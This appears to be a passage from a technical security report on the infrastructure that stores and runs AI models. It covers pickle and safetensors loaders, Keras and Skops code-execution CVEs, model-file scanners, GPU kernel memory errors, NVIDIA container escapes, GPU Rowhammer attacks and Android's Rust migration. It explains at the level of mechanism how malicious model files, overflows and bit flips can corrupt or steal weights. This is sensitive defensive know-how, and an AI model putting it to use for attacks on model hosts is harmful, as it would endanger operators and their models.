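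The restricted loader has also had flaws. In April 2025, PyTorch's maintainers disclosed CVE-2025-32434, which affected versions up to 2.5.1 and let a malicious file run code even with the mode switched on. In January 2026, they disclosed CVE-2026-24747, which let a malicious file corrupt memory through the restricted loader and possibly run code, and which they fixed in version 2.10.0. The second flaw shows that a loader can block every dangerous function and still pass bad values to the native code underneath.

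### The safetensors format and its Rust library

Hugging Face's developers designed safetensors so that a model file would have no instructions to restrict. The file has three parts:

1. The first eight bytes hold a single number, the length of the header.
2. The header is written in JSON, a text format for structured data. For each tensor it gives a name, a number type, a shape, and the positions where the tensor's data starts and ends. It can also hold notes in plain text.
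3. The rest of the file is the raw numbers.

The safetensors format has no field for the name of a function that the loader should call. A date would be stored as text, and the program reading the file would have to decide what to do with it.

A loader can still mishandle lengths and shapes, as the GGUF overflows show. The safetensors library, whose core is written in Rust, checks the whole header before it gives the program any tensor. It rejects a header longer than the file or longer than 100 megabytes. Each tensor's data must start exactly where the previous tensor's data ended, so there can be no gaps or overlaps. The library then calculates each tensor's size by multiplying its dimensions by the size of each number, using arithmetic that reports an overflow instead of wrapping around. This size must match the space between the tensor's start and end positions, and the last tensor must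 end where the file ends.

These checks would catch the tensor from the worked example, whose shape requires 33,554,432 bytes in a file that holds only 1,000,000. The library rejects the file whether the header gives an end position that fits the shape, which is past the end of the file, or one that fits the file, which leaves too little space for the shape.

In 2023 Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI commissioned Trail of Bits to audit the safetensors library. The auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. They did find imprecise wording in the description of the format, and missing checks that allowed someone to build a polyglot, a file that is valid in two formats at once. A scanner might read such a file as harmless safetensors while another program loads it as a more dangerous format. The developers fixed these problems and extended their tests.

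The Rust code lacked these checks, and the compiler did not flag their absence because they had nothing to do with memory. An audit also covers only the code the auditors examine. Some programs read safetensors files with their own C++ code, which gets none of the Rust library's checks automatically.

The library is safe for two separate reasons, which the following table separates by comparing it with other formats and loaders.

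| | Loader in a memory-unsafe language | Loader in a memory-safe language |
|---|---|---|
| **The file can contain instructions** | TensorFlow's saved models: operations that write files, plus memory errors in C++ | Pickle in Python: runs code by design |
| **The file contains only numbers and text** | GGUF in llama.cpp: heap overflows | safetensors in Rust: protected against both |

A careless C++ rewrite of the safetensors library could have overflows like those in the GGUF parser, but the format would still have no instruction for running a command. A complete pickle loader written in Rust would be as dangerous as the original if it called whatever Python functions a file named.

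### Keras and Skops: JSON that turns into code

Digregorio and colleagues tested whether a format is safe just because it is based on JSON. They first read the documentation of five popular machine learning frameworks and five model-sharing sites, and recorded what each one stores and what it promises about security. They then looked for flaws in the safe mode of Keras, a framework closely tied to TensorFlow, and in Skops, a library for saving models from scikit-learn, which people use for simpler kinds of machine learning. Both systems promise security while restoring a complete model, including its structure.

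The researchers examined the source code by hand and found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a model file run code. The flaws received seven CVE numbers.

| Software | CVE | CVSS score | Cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras | CVE-2025-1550 | 7.3 | The loader accepted functions from outside Keras as layers | Imports only from trusted modules |
| Keras | CVE-2025-8747 and 9906 | 8.6 each | A file could misuse Keras's own functions, including one that switches off safe mode | Stricter checks on what a file can use |
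| Keras | CVE-2025-9905 | 7.3 | The loader ignored safe mode for an older file format | Safe mode extended to that format |
| Skops | CVE-2025-54412 and 54413 | 8.7 each | The loader acted on values that the security check had not covered properly | The check now covers them |
| Skops | CVE-2025-54886 | 8.4 | One function switched to a pickle-based loader without warning | The user has to allow it |

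None of these is a memory error, and only two involve loading an old format with weaker protection. In the others, the file is ordinary JSON containing text such as the name of a layer, and the loader finds the Python code matching that name and runs it. Pickle does much the same thing more explicitly. Digregorio and colleagues conclude that, for both text and pickle files, the danger depends on how much the format lets its author express. They consider ONNX less exposed because it allows only a fixed set of operations, though it can't represent every model.

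Google's security team first declined to fix the flaw in the older Keras format and told the researchers that it no longer treated safe mode as a security boundary. The team wrote that "models are code", which is also the principle behind TensorFlow's security policy. The Keras developers disagreed and fixed the flaw in version 3.11.3.

Many users would not have known that safe mode offered so little protection. The researchers surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models. When shown code with safe mode off, 44 worried that a model might run malicious code, but only 8 did when safe mode was on. The sample is small, and most participants worked in machine learning rather than security, as do most people who load models. Many users are also slow to update. After the first Keras fix, people still downloaded some versions from 2023 far more often than most of the newer ones.

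### Scanners and dynamic analysis

Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded files. Several weeks after the Keras and Skops flaws became public, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their test exploits with the site's permission. One scanner checked for pickle content only in files with certain extensions, so it missed a malicious pickle with an unusual extension. None of the scanners supported the Skops format, and the site labelled two working exploits "Safe". It also labelled harmless Keras models "Unsafe" because they contained a type of layer that can hold code.

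Scanners of this kind look for known patterns. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a system that runs the model and records its system calls. These are the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. The system compares them with a list of what a model normally needs while it loads, trains or answers a request. A model that starts another program while loading, for instance, would stand out.

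The researchers looked for public flaws that let a malicious model attack the computer running it. They found eight CVEs, seven in Keras and one in PyTorch, and used 23 test exploits for them. Eight more exploits came from a flaw that was not yet public and from an attack that misuses TensorFlow's ordinary functions. The system detected all 31 exploits and raised no false alarms on 77,974 real models from Hugging Face. They report a false alarm rate above 20 percent for PickleBall, an earlier system that restricts what each pickle file may do.

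This is a strong result, but the attackers in the test didn't know about the system. A real attacker might write a model that behaves normally until it detects that it is outside the test environment. The approach should also catch some attacks that exploit memory errors, since an attacker who takes over a program this way normally has to make unusual system calls afterwards. It would not detect a model that only gives wrong answers.

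### What a change of language would remove

Switching to a memory-safe language would not by itself have prevented any of the 18 CVEs listed here for Merlin, the network messages, Keras and Skops. It might have prevented the memory corruption in PyTorch's restricted loader. These CVEs are not representative of all loading flaws, because the GGUF parser has had many overflows that Rust would have stopped. For a company that loads pickle files, however, memory errors matter much less than the format, because an attacker who can supply a pickle file can run code more easily without exploiting a memory error.

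A rewrite in Rust would usually get rid of pickle as well, but so would a rewrite in C++. Pickle depends on Python's ability to find and call almost any function by name while a program runs. Compiled languages such as Rust and C++ normally can't do this, so their programmers choose a data format instead. Developers can also keep the Python code and change the format, as Meta's did in Llama Stack with far less work than a rewrite.

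A frontier company controls the programs that write and read its checkpoints, so it can store weights in safetensors or a similar format without waiting for anyone else. Removing pickle from messages between its servers is harder, because there may be many kinds of message and some of the code may come from open-source projects. Still, searching that code for pickle is much easier than searching a C++ program for every unchecked length. The company would still want a memory-safe parser for whatever format it chose, particularly on machines where staff open models from outside.

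## CUDA kernels, GPU drivers and container isolation

The safetensors library can check that a tensor's data has the right length, but it cannot check how a program will use the numbers. Most of them are processed on a GPU, where kernels calculate memory addresses from the tensor's dimensions and sometimes from the numbers themselves. CUDA C++ does not check these addresses. An error in a kernel normally affects only the program that launched it. The GPU driver and the software that sets up containers keep different programs and customers apart, so a flaw in either can expose a model that the attacker should not be able to access.

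### How a GPU kernel finds its data

A program on an ordinary processor might double 1,000 numbers in a loop, one after another. A CUDA program can launch a separate thread for each number instead. The GPU groups threads into blocks of a fixed size, and each thread can look up its block's number and its own number within the block. With 256 threads per block, the program needs four blocks, and each thread works out which number to double:

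position = block number × 256 + thread number

Thread 10 of block 2 gets position 522. The thread multiplies this position by the size in bytes of one number and adds the result to the tensor's starting address.

Four blocks contain 1,024 threads, 24 more than the tensor has elements. The programmer has to add a condition that stops any thread whose position is 1,000 or higher (positions start at 0). Without it, the extra threads read and write past the end of the tensor. Tensors with several dimensions need longer formulas to combine the row, column and other indices into one position, and the program also calculates the number of blocks from the dimensions. A mistake in any of these formulas, or a product too large for a 32-bit integer, can cause an out-of-bounds access.

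An out-of-bounds memory access in a CUDA kernel often has no visible effect. A GPU, like a CPU, reports an error only if the program has no usable memory at that address. But GPU memory pages tend to be large, and frameworks such as PyTorch request big blocks from the driver and divide them among many tensors, so the bytes after one tensor usually belong to another tensor or are spare. A stray write to another tensor may shift the model's output slightly, which is hard to distinguish from rounding error. Even when the GPU reports an error, the program on the CPU has often moved on, so the message may appear at an unrelated line of code.

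Kernels mostly use three kinds of memory. (CUDA's shared memory is unrelated to the region that processes share in NVIDIA's Triton server.)

| Memory space | Threads meant to use it | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Global | All threads in the program | Weights, inputs and outputs |
| Shared | Threads in one block | Pieces of a tensor in frequent use |
| Local | One thread | Temporary variables, sometimes return addresses |

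Guo, Zhang and Yang (2024), in *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit*, found that one GPU thread can reach another's local memory, which is supposed to be private. The GPU keeps local memory in the same chips as global memory, and each local memory location has a second address that works for every thread. An out-of-bounds write that starts in global memory can therefore change another thread's temporary data. For some other combinations of starting and target memory, the outcome depends on which instruction the compiler chose, so a programmer can't predict it from the source code.

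Use-after-free bugs matter less on GPUs. Kernels can allocate and free memory while they run, but this is slow, and Guo and colleagues found no common CUDA program that did it.

### Processor defences missing from GPUs

Earlier researchers had concluded that an attacker could not take over a GPU program through a buffer overflow, partly because they thought an attacker could not reach the return addresses. Guo and colleagues found that the compiler sometimes puts a return address on the stack, in local memory, such as when a function has too many variables for the GPU's registers. They also checked for the defences that make memory errors harder to exploit on CPUs.

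| Defence | Purpose | State on the NVIDIA GPUs tested |
|---|---|---|
| Data execution prevention | Stops the processor from running data as instructions | Missing |
| Write-protected code | Stops a program from changing its own instructions | Missing |
| Stack canaries | Reveal an overflow by placing a secret value in front of the return address | Missing |
| Address space layout randomisation | Hides where code and data are | Present, with gaps |

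Even when switched on, the randomisation had no effect on virtual GPUs, which cloud companies use to divide a GPU among customers. It also did not cover an NVIDIA library that the driver loads with every CUDA program, always at the same address. An attacker can chain together fragments of code from that library, although the researchers found too few useful fragments for arbitrary calculations. They confirmed the weaknesses on four generations of GPU, with drivers released between July 2021 and March 2024.

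To test the consequences, the researchers attacked four image-recognition models on a cloud server, acting as a remote user who could only send requests. The attack overwrote some of the weights in each model's first layer with large values. Changing a tenth of those weights reduced a vision transformer's accuracy from 93.64 percent to 0.09 percent and ResNet-50's from 84.97 percent to 58.21 percent. The damage also affected later users, because a server normally keeps the weights in GPU memory between requests. A second attack, which could not choose the new values, had little effect on either model when it changed the same share of weights.

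The researchers planted the buffer overflow themselves because they knew of no exploitable one in PyTorch or similar frameworks. They also assumed that the attacker knew where the weights were in memory. The experiment is good evidence of what an attacker could do with an overflow in a GPU kernel, but not of how common such overflows are. On that question, the researchers cite an earlier study of 175 GPU programs, which found 13 buffer overflows in seven of them.

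The attack changed weights instead of stealing them, and theft would probably be harder. An attacker's code on the GPU could read the weights in global memory, but a kernel normally can't open a network connection. The attacker would have to hide the weights in the model's responses or also take over the program running on the CPU. If each response carried 4 kilobytes of stolen data, stealing a one-terabyte model would take 250 million responses.

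Guo and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA in October 2023, and NVIDIA acknowledged them. *GPU-Fuzz* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) still describes GPUs as lacking separation between code and data. It cites Guo and colleagues' 2024 study for this without repeating the test, and two of that study's three authors also worked on *GPU-Fuzz*, so its description is weak evidence about NVIDIA's newest GPUs.

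### GPU-Fuzz

In GPU-Fuzz, Li and colleagues looked for real bugs, which the 2024 study had lacked. Most tools for testing machine learning software generate many different neural networks and compare the results. GPU-Fuzz instead varies the settings of individual operations, because a kernel's memory accesses depend on those settings.

Random settings would mostly be invalid, and the framework would reject them before launching a kernel. The researchers therefore wrote down the rules that valid settings obey. In a convolution, for example, a small filter moves across an image, and the size of the output follows from the other settings:

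output size = (input size + 2 × padding − dilation × (filter size − 1) − 1) ÷ stride + 1

Padding is the width of the blank border around the image, dilation is the spacing between the filter's points, and stride is how far the filter moves at each step. If the image is 128 pixels wide, the filter is 5 pixels wide, and padding, dilation and stride are all 1, the output is (128 + 2 − 4 − 1) ÷ 1 + 1 = 126 pixels wide. Two of the researchers spent about a month extracting 45 such rules for 13 operations from the documentation.

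A solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of formulas, then produces the settings for each test. GPU-Fuzz runs the operation with these settings in PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle (a framework from Baidu) under Compute Sanitizer, an NVIDIA tool that reports invalid memory accesses. Solvers tend to return similar answers, often at the edge of the permitted range, so after each test GPU-Fuzz picks one setting at random and forbids the value it just used. It also forbids values with the same hash, which pushes the solver towards different parts of the range.

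This uncovered 13 previously unknown bugs. Seven were memory errors, and five of those were silent, meaning the framework kept running without reporting anything.

| Framework | Silent memory errors | Other memory errors | Other bugs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| TensorFlow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| PaddlePaddle | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 5 | 2 | 6 | 13 |

Three of the five silent errors were out-of-bounds writes to global memory, in two pooling operations and one that pads a tensor's edges. The fourth was a write to a misaligned address, and the fifth was an out-of-bounds read from shared memory. Without Compute Sanitizer, GPU-Fuzz would probably have missed all five. The usual causes were a miscalculated number of blocks or a fault in the check that stops surplus threads. Most of the six other bugs were overflows or invalid settings that made the launch fail.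 By the time of the paper, 11 of the 13 bugs had been confirmed and one more had a fix.

The table is a poor basis for ranking the frameworks because the researchers tested a 2024 version of PyTorch but a newer version of TensorFlow, and 13 operations are a small part of any framework. Their comparison with another fuzzer, NNSmith, again shows the problem with counting bugs. In four-hour runs on PyTorch, GPU-Fuzz found an average of 106 bugs, 26 of them memory errors, while NNSmith found 296, mostly differences in numerical results. Since GPU-Fuzz found only 13 distinct bugs across all three frameworks, the 106 must include many repeats.

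An outsider could rarely trigger these bugs in a company's own model, because the developer chooses the filter size, stride and padding, and users control at most the size of the input. Someone who supplies a whole model can choose all of these values, but TensorFlow's maintainers, for example, already treat supplying a model as equivalent to supplying a program. Li and colleagues do not report an exploit for any of the 13 bugs.

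### GPTQModel and numbers in a checkpoint

The contents of a model file can also cause an out-of-bounds access, even if all the sizes in its header are correct. In *AI Security at Scale*, a 2026 talk at the CanSecWest security conference, Keys presented a case in GPTQModel, a library for quantization, which compresses a model by storing each weight in fewer bits.

In a common form of quantization, groups of weights share scales, numbers that the program multiplies the weights by to recover their approximate original values. If a layer has 4,096 rows of weights in groups of 128, it needs 32 sets of scales, numbered 0 to 31. The model file can include a list of which group each row belongs to. If that list assigns a row to group 40, a kernel that doesn't check the group number will read past the end of the table of scales.

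Keys traced values in a checkpoint to an out-of-bounds read of GPU memory in the code that launches GPTQModel's decompression kernel. The kernel is written in Triton, a GPU programming language that handles much of the arithmetic on thread numbers automatically, but programmers still have to specify which accesses are valid. The talk's abstract gives no CVE number or fix for the flaw.

Storing the checkpoint in safetensors would not prevent this kind of error. The list of groups is an ordinary tensor of the right size, so it would pass all the checks in the Rust library. Keys points out that each field in a file may be valid while the relationship between two fields is unsafe, and reports similar patterns in vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp.

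The likely consequences are a crash or a model with wrong weights. An attacker trying to read other data this way would have to infer it from the model's answers, because the kernel mixes whatever it reads into the weights. Preventing this also takes little compute, because a loader only has to compare the 4,096 group numbers with the number of scales once, before the model answers any requests.

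### Bounds-checking tools for GPU code

Compute Sanitizer works on compiled programs. It intercepts each instruction as the program runs and checks memory accesses before they happen, which slows the program considerably. The slowdown matters less in testing. GPU-Fuzz ran about 51,860 tests in four hours with the tool switched on, or three to four per second. A company would be unlikely to accept the slowdown in a service that answers users' requests.

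cuCatch adds its checks when the program is compiled. It records the limits of each block of memory in a table and, where possible, stores the number of the table entry in unused bits of the pointer. The program can then look up the limits at each access, and it can also detect some uses of memory after its release. According to Guo and colleagues, cuCatch slows programs much less than Compute Sanitizer, but neither tool catches every error.

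Two research tools, GMOD and clARMOR, put known values before and after each block of memory and regularly check whether those values have changed. This adds very little overhead because the tools do not check individual accesses. However, they miss all out-of-bounds reads, which change nothing. They also miss writes that land beyond the known values, as many GPU errors do when the mistake is in a multiplication.

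A framework can check dimensions on the CPU before it launches a kernel, which takes almost no time because one comparison covers thousands of threads. Many of the missing checks in TensorFlow's advisories were of this kind. But a check at launch does not catch a mistake in the kernel's own indexing formula. To catch that, a safe GPU language would have to either prove the formula correct at compile time or check it in every thread.

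### The GPU driver

The GPU driver is memory-unsafe code with far more power than a CUDA kernel. It reserves global memory, loads kernels onto the GPU and maintains the page tables, which determine what memory each program can use. Each program has its own page table, so an out-of-bounds access in one program's kernel normally cannot reach another program's weights. This protection holds only if the driver sets up the tables correctly and nobody else can change them.

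An attacker who corrupts memory in the part of the GPU driver that runs inside the operating system may gain control of the whole machine, including every model on it. The attacker normally has to be running code on the machine already to call the driver, so exploiting a driver flaw is usually the second step of an attack. For example, someone who had taken over a sandboxed image decoder might use such a flaw to escape the sandbox, unless the decoder had no access to the GPU.

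The danger is greater for cloud companies, which let strangers run their own GPU programs. These companies also risk leaking data left in GPU memory between jobs. According to slides from a talk at the Southern California Linux Expo (2026), 181 megabytes leak per query to a language model, enough for an attacker to reconstruct the answer. The speaker recommended that drivers overwrite memory with zeros and that operators use hardware partitions to separate customers. Bounds checks would not prevent this leak, because the program that reads the leftover data accesses only memory it has been given.

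### Two escapes from NVIDIA's containers

Companies often run GPU programs in containers. A container has its own files and its own view of the system, but it shares the host's operating system kernel, so it needs access to the host's GPU driver. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit provides this access by making the GPU and the driver's files available inside the container as it starts. Parts of the toolkit run with high privileges on the host during this step. The Southern California Linux Expo slides mention critical flaws in this step that let attackers take over the host.

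Two of the toolkit's best-known vulnerabilities, CVE-2024-0132 and CVE-2025-23266, are generally described as logic flaws. An attacker can exploit either with a malicious container image, the package of files from which a container starts.

| Flaw | Class | Cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | Race between a check and its use | Something the toolkit has checked can change before the toolkit uses it | Access to the host's files |
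| CVE-2025-23266 | Untrusted search path | A privileged program on the host accepts a setting from the container image | Code execution on the host |

The first flaw is a timing error involving files, which a program in Rust or Go can also contain. It differs from the races that the NSA counts as memory errors. The second flaw is closer to those in Keras, where a loader trusted a name from the file. NVIDIA fixed both by updating the toolkit.

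These two flaws are probably more useful for stealing weights than any of the GPU kernel bugs. The Southern California Linux Expo slides describe a scenario in which one customer escapes from a container and copies another customer's weights directly from the host's memory. The attacker does not need to defeat address randomisation or know the model's layout on the GPU, but does have to get an image onto the machine. This is easy on a cloud service that runs customers' images and much harder at a company that builds its own.

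An attacker can also target server firmware, below the level of drivers and containers. In 2019, researchers at Eclypsium, a firmware security company, found that malicious code in a server's baseboard management controller could remain there when the server passed from one cloud customer to the next.

Confidential computing, which encrypts a program's memory to keep the host from reading it, would limit what an attacker gains by escaping a container. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists administrators reading a customer's memory among the threats covered, but excludes vulnerable inference code inside the protected area.

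### Rowhammer on GPUs

A program can also change memory it has no right to touch without making an out-of-bounds access, through a hardware fault called Rowhammer. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in rows that are very close together. When a program accesses one row many times in quick succession, charge leaks from the neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip. A memory-safe language does not prevent this, because the attacker's program reads only its own data.

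Researchers had known about Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory for over a decade before *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated it on an NVIDIA GPU. The attack flipped only eight bits across the four memory banks tested on an RTX A6000, a workstation card, but a single flip reduced a model's accuracy from 80 percent to 0.1 percent, according to Osborne's *AI's hidden attack surface* (2026).

This is possible because a 16-bit floating-point number has five bits for its exponent, which sets the number's scale. If a weight is 0.5 and the highest of these bits flips from 0 to 1, the weight becomes 0.5 × 2¹⁶ = 32,768. Calculations that use it then give enormous results, which spread through the later layers. Flipping one of the number's lowest bits would barely change the weight.

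TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reports that NVIDIA advised customers to enable error-correcting code (ECC). ECC stores extra bits with each small piece of data, which let the GPU correct one flipped bit and detect two. Three or more flips in the same piece may lead the GPU to "correct" the data to a wrong value. The demonstration produced so few flips that even two in the same piece were very unlikely.

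Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) showed in *GPUThor* that this advice is no longer sufficient for the cards they tested. Memory chips detect rows that a program accesses unusually often and refresh the charge in neighbouring rows. Earlier attacks on GPUs hid the rows they were hammering among decoys, but wasted many accesses because they accessed both equally often. Lin and colleagues worked out when the chips refresh neighbouring rows and how GPUs merge repeated requests, and used this to hammer their chosen rows far more often than the decoys.

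The table compares GPUThor with four earlier attacks on the same model of card. Some depend on the state of the IOMMU, a component that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach.

| Attack | Bit flips per gigabyte | Furthest result |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Lower model accuracy |
| GeForge | 18 | Higher privileges on the host, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Higher privileges on the host, with the IOMMU on |
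| GDDRHammer | 758 | Higher privileges on the host, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Higher privileges on the host, with ECC on |

Lin and colleagues counted more than 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on another card, an RTX A5000, not far below the 550,000 that a leading attack produced on ordinary memory. Across the four card models, they found 387 places where two bits flipped within one ECC unit and two places where three did. With ECC on, the A6000 had an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each one made the GPU unusable until someone reset it.

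The attacks that gain privileges change the GPU's page tables instead of the weights. An attacker who controls a page table entry can point it at another program's memory and then work towards root access on the host. Rowhammer can therefore lead to theft as well as sabotage. Lin and colleagues told NVIDIA about GPUThor on 29 April 2026, and NVIDIA asked them to wait until 25 August, when it planned to publish a security notice.

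The attacker has to run their own kernels on the same GPU, either as another customer of a shared card or through an ordinary account on the machine. Sending prompts to a model is not enough. The affected cards use GDDR6 memory, while the large GPUs in AI data centres mostly use high-bandwidth memory. *GPUHammer* reports no flips on an A100, a data centre GPU with high-bandwidth memory, but it also reports none on an RTX 3080, which has GDDR6. The later increase from 16 flips per gigabyte to over 100,000 on one model of card is a reason to be cautious about a negative result from 2025.

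An October 2026 report from Eclypsium, which worked with NVIDIA (Eclypsium, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, 2026), described another way to change weights in memory, without using Rowhammer. According to Geller's *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (2026), the attacker tampers with the firmware and other software of the machine that runs the model, and the host is the easiest target. In the report's example, a subtle change makes a coding model more likely to choose an unsafe software library.

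Operators normally verify a model by checking its files before loading them. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes the report's warning that a component with enough privileges can change the weights after this check. An attacker would first need to gain those privileges through a driver flaw, a container escape or malicious firmware, and could usually use them to read the weights too. An operator could repeat the check on the copy in GPU memory while the model runs, but a compromised driver might return the original weights to the checking program.

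## Android's move from C++ to Rust

Judging each bug in hindsight, a memory-safe language would have prevented many of the flaws described so far. Google has measured the effect across a whole operating system. Around 2019, the Android team began moving new development to memory-safe languages, leaving most of the old code alone, and it introduced Rust as a direct replacement for C and C++. Android serves a very different purpose from machine learning software, but no AI company appears to have published a comparable record.

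### The fall in Android's memory errors

Google (2022) reported that memory errors among Android's vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) projected 36 for 2024, based on the 27 counted by September. Vander Stoep, a Google engineer, reported in *Rust in Android* (2025) that memory errors fell below 20 percent of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025, but gave no count for that year.

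The last two columns below follow from Google's figures by division, so they are approximate.

| Year | Share of memory errors | Memory errors | All vulnerabilities | Other vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76 percent | 223 | 293 | 70 |
| 2022 | 35 percent | 85 | 243 | 158 |
| 2024 | 24 percent | 36 (projected) | 150 | 114 |
| 2025 | Below 20 percent | Not given | Not given | Not given |

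The share exaggerates the improvement, because the number of other vulnerabilities more than doubled between 2019 and 2022. If that number had stayed at 70, the share in 2022 would have been 55 percent instead of 35. The count is the better measure, and it still fell by 84 percent in five years, despite a slight rise in 2023, when Google received an unusually large number of reports.

According to the technology news site 9to5Google, these figures cover flaws in Android's security bulletins, including critical and high-severity ones reported through Google's reward programme. They do not include undiscovered flaws.

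Google does not seem to have published a share for 2026. *Google Fixes 216 Android Vulnerabilities* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports 216 fixes in the November update alone, more than the table implies for all of 2024. The two totals may not cover the same components or severities, and the November figure includes flaws of every kind, so the comparison does not show whether memory errors have increased.

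### Why the number falls without a rewrite

Most of Android's code was still memory-unsafe in 2024. Google's explanation for the fall in memory errors is that they are concentrated in new code. People gradually find and fix the flaws in existing code, so fewer remain if it isn't changed much. Google cites a large 2022 study of open-source software, which found that most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code.

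If flaws disappear at a constant rate, the number left after *t* years is

flaws left = original flaws × e^(−t ÷ L)

where L is the average time a flaw survives. With the average of 2.5 years that Google uses, five-year-old code has 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code, and half of any group of flaws is gone after about 1.7 years. The lifetimes in the 2022 study give a smaller ratio, 3.4, which corresponds to an average of about 4.1 years and a half-life of 2.8.

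Suppose a C++ project has 1,000 undiscovered memory errors with a half-life of two years, so people find 500 of them in the first two years. If the developers also write enough new C++ to leave another 500 undiscovered errors at the end of every two years, the total stays at 1,000 despite the fixes.

Now suppose the developers move to Rust gradually, so that new C++ adds 400 errors in the first two years, then 200, then 100, then none. For simplicity, the Rust code adds none.

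| Years from the start | Keep writing C++ | Move gradually to Rust | Write no more C++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 900 | 500 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 650 | 250 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 425 | 125 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 213 | 63 |

In the middle column, the project contains more C++ after six years than at the start, but fewer than half as many undiscovered errors. Google's own simulation has the same result. It assumes that the code base doubles every six years and that switching languages takes ten years.

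Even so, 213 errors remain after eight years. That is a large improvement for a company that has to patch hundreds of millions of phones, but it is less reassuring to one protecting a single set of model weights, because a thief may need only one error in the right place.

### The assumption about old code

The calculation depends on old code staying mostly unchanged apart from bug fixes. A developer who adds a feature to a ten-year-old file can introduce a new error and may also break an assumption that the rest of the file relies on, so the file's age is then a poor guide to how safe it is.

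It also depends on people continuing to look for flaws. A library that nobody examines may have as many flaws after ten years as on its first day. The lifetimes cover only flaws that somebody found, so they probably understate how long the hardest-to-find flaws last.

Some very old flaws were reported in 2026. MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* (2026) describes one in EDK II, software that many servers run as they start up. news.jamesst.one's *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* covers several remotely exploitable flaws in the Linux kernel. With an average lifetime of 2.5 years, about one flaw in 1,300 would survive for 18 years and one in 10,000 for 23. Projects of that size may well have had thousands of flaws, so a few discoveries like these do not contradict Google's argument. A steady stream of them would contradict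 it, because it would mean that much of the apparent decay came from earlier search methods missing old flaws.

Google has also used Rust to replace some old code that reads complicated data from untrusted sources, including Chromium's parsers for PNG images, JSON and web fonts. Google's *Bringing Rust to the Pixel Baseband* describes a similar replacement in the Pixel 10's modem, where a Rust parser now reads messages from the domain name system, which translates names into network addresses. The modem has tens of megabytes of other code, most of it memory-unsafe, and a Google engineer quoted in Help Net Security's *Google makes it harder to exploit Pixel 10 modem firmware* warned that critical memory errors may remain there.

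Rewriting old code is also getting easier. Google's security team used AI to translate giflib, a C library for GIF images, into Rust. The team checked the translation with differential fuzzing, which gives both versions the same odd inputs and looks for differences in the results. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the new version runs about as fast as the old one, but that the translation still needed human oversight. If such translations become routine, there will be less reason to leave old parsers as they are.

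### Vulnerability density in Rust and C++

Google has found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Vander Stoep compares this with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million lines for Android's C and C++, and calls the difference a more than thousandfold reduction.

An estimate based on one flaw is rough. If such flaws turn up at random, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.005 to 1.1 flaws per million lines. Even at the upper end, the Rust code has about 900 times fewer flaws per line than the C++ code.

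The Rust code is also newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws. With an average lifetime of 2.5 years, the decay formula implies that a third of the flaws in a piece of code should be found in the first year and 55 percent in the first two. If all of the Rust were only a year old, the true number of flaws might be three times the number found. This correction is far too small to explain the gap, unless researchers have looked at the Rust code much less closely than the C++.

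A more serious weakness is that the comparison uses historical C++, much of which predates Google's current tests and defences. Some of it may also do riskier work than the code the team chose to write in Rust. A fairer test would compare Rust with C++ that the same teams wrote in the same years for similar purposes. Rust's advantage would probably be smaller than a thousandfold, though still very large. Vander Stoep also does not explain how Google calculated the figure of 1,000.

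Google's figures on the development process come closer to such a test because they compare changes of similar size by Android developers, many of whom write both C++ and Rust.

| Measure | Rust compared with C++ |
|---|---|
| Revisions before approval | About 20 percent fewer |
| Time in code review | About 25 percent less |
| Rollbacks of medium and large changes | About a quarter as many |

Rust changes are less often rolled back, or withdrawn after causing a problem, which suggests that Rust prevents other mistakes besides memory errors. However, a typical C++ change may modify an old component that many others depend on, while a typical Rust change may add to a newer and tidier one. Comparing changes of similar size does not remove that difference. The figures are good evidence that Rust did not slow the Android team down, and weaker evidence that the language itself made the team faster.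 They leave out the cost of training engineers and building tools.

### Unsafe Rust and the CrabbyAVIF near-miss

Rust lets a programmer mark a block of code "unsafe", which allows a few operations that the compiler cannot verify, such as using a raw memory address. Programs need this to call C libraries or control hardware. About 4 percent of Android's Rust, or some 200,000 lines, is in such blocks. If unsafe Rust were as error-prone as Android's historical C++, one would expect about 200 vulnerabilities in those lines.

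The vulnerability Google found, CVE-2025-48530, was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, an AVIF image decoder. The Hacker News (2025) gives it a CVSS score of 8.1 and reports that it could have led to remote code execution. Google fixed it before the code appeared in a public release.

Android's memory allocator, Scudo, would have stopped an attacker from using this flaw anyway. It puts guard pages, which no program may touch, around large blocks of memory, so the overflow caused a crash instead of silently changing other data. The crash helped Google find the flaw, although the crash report did not clearly identify an overflow as the cause, which slowed the investigation. Scudo is Android's default allocator, but phone makers do not have to use it.

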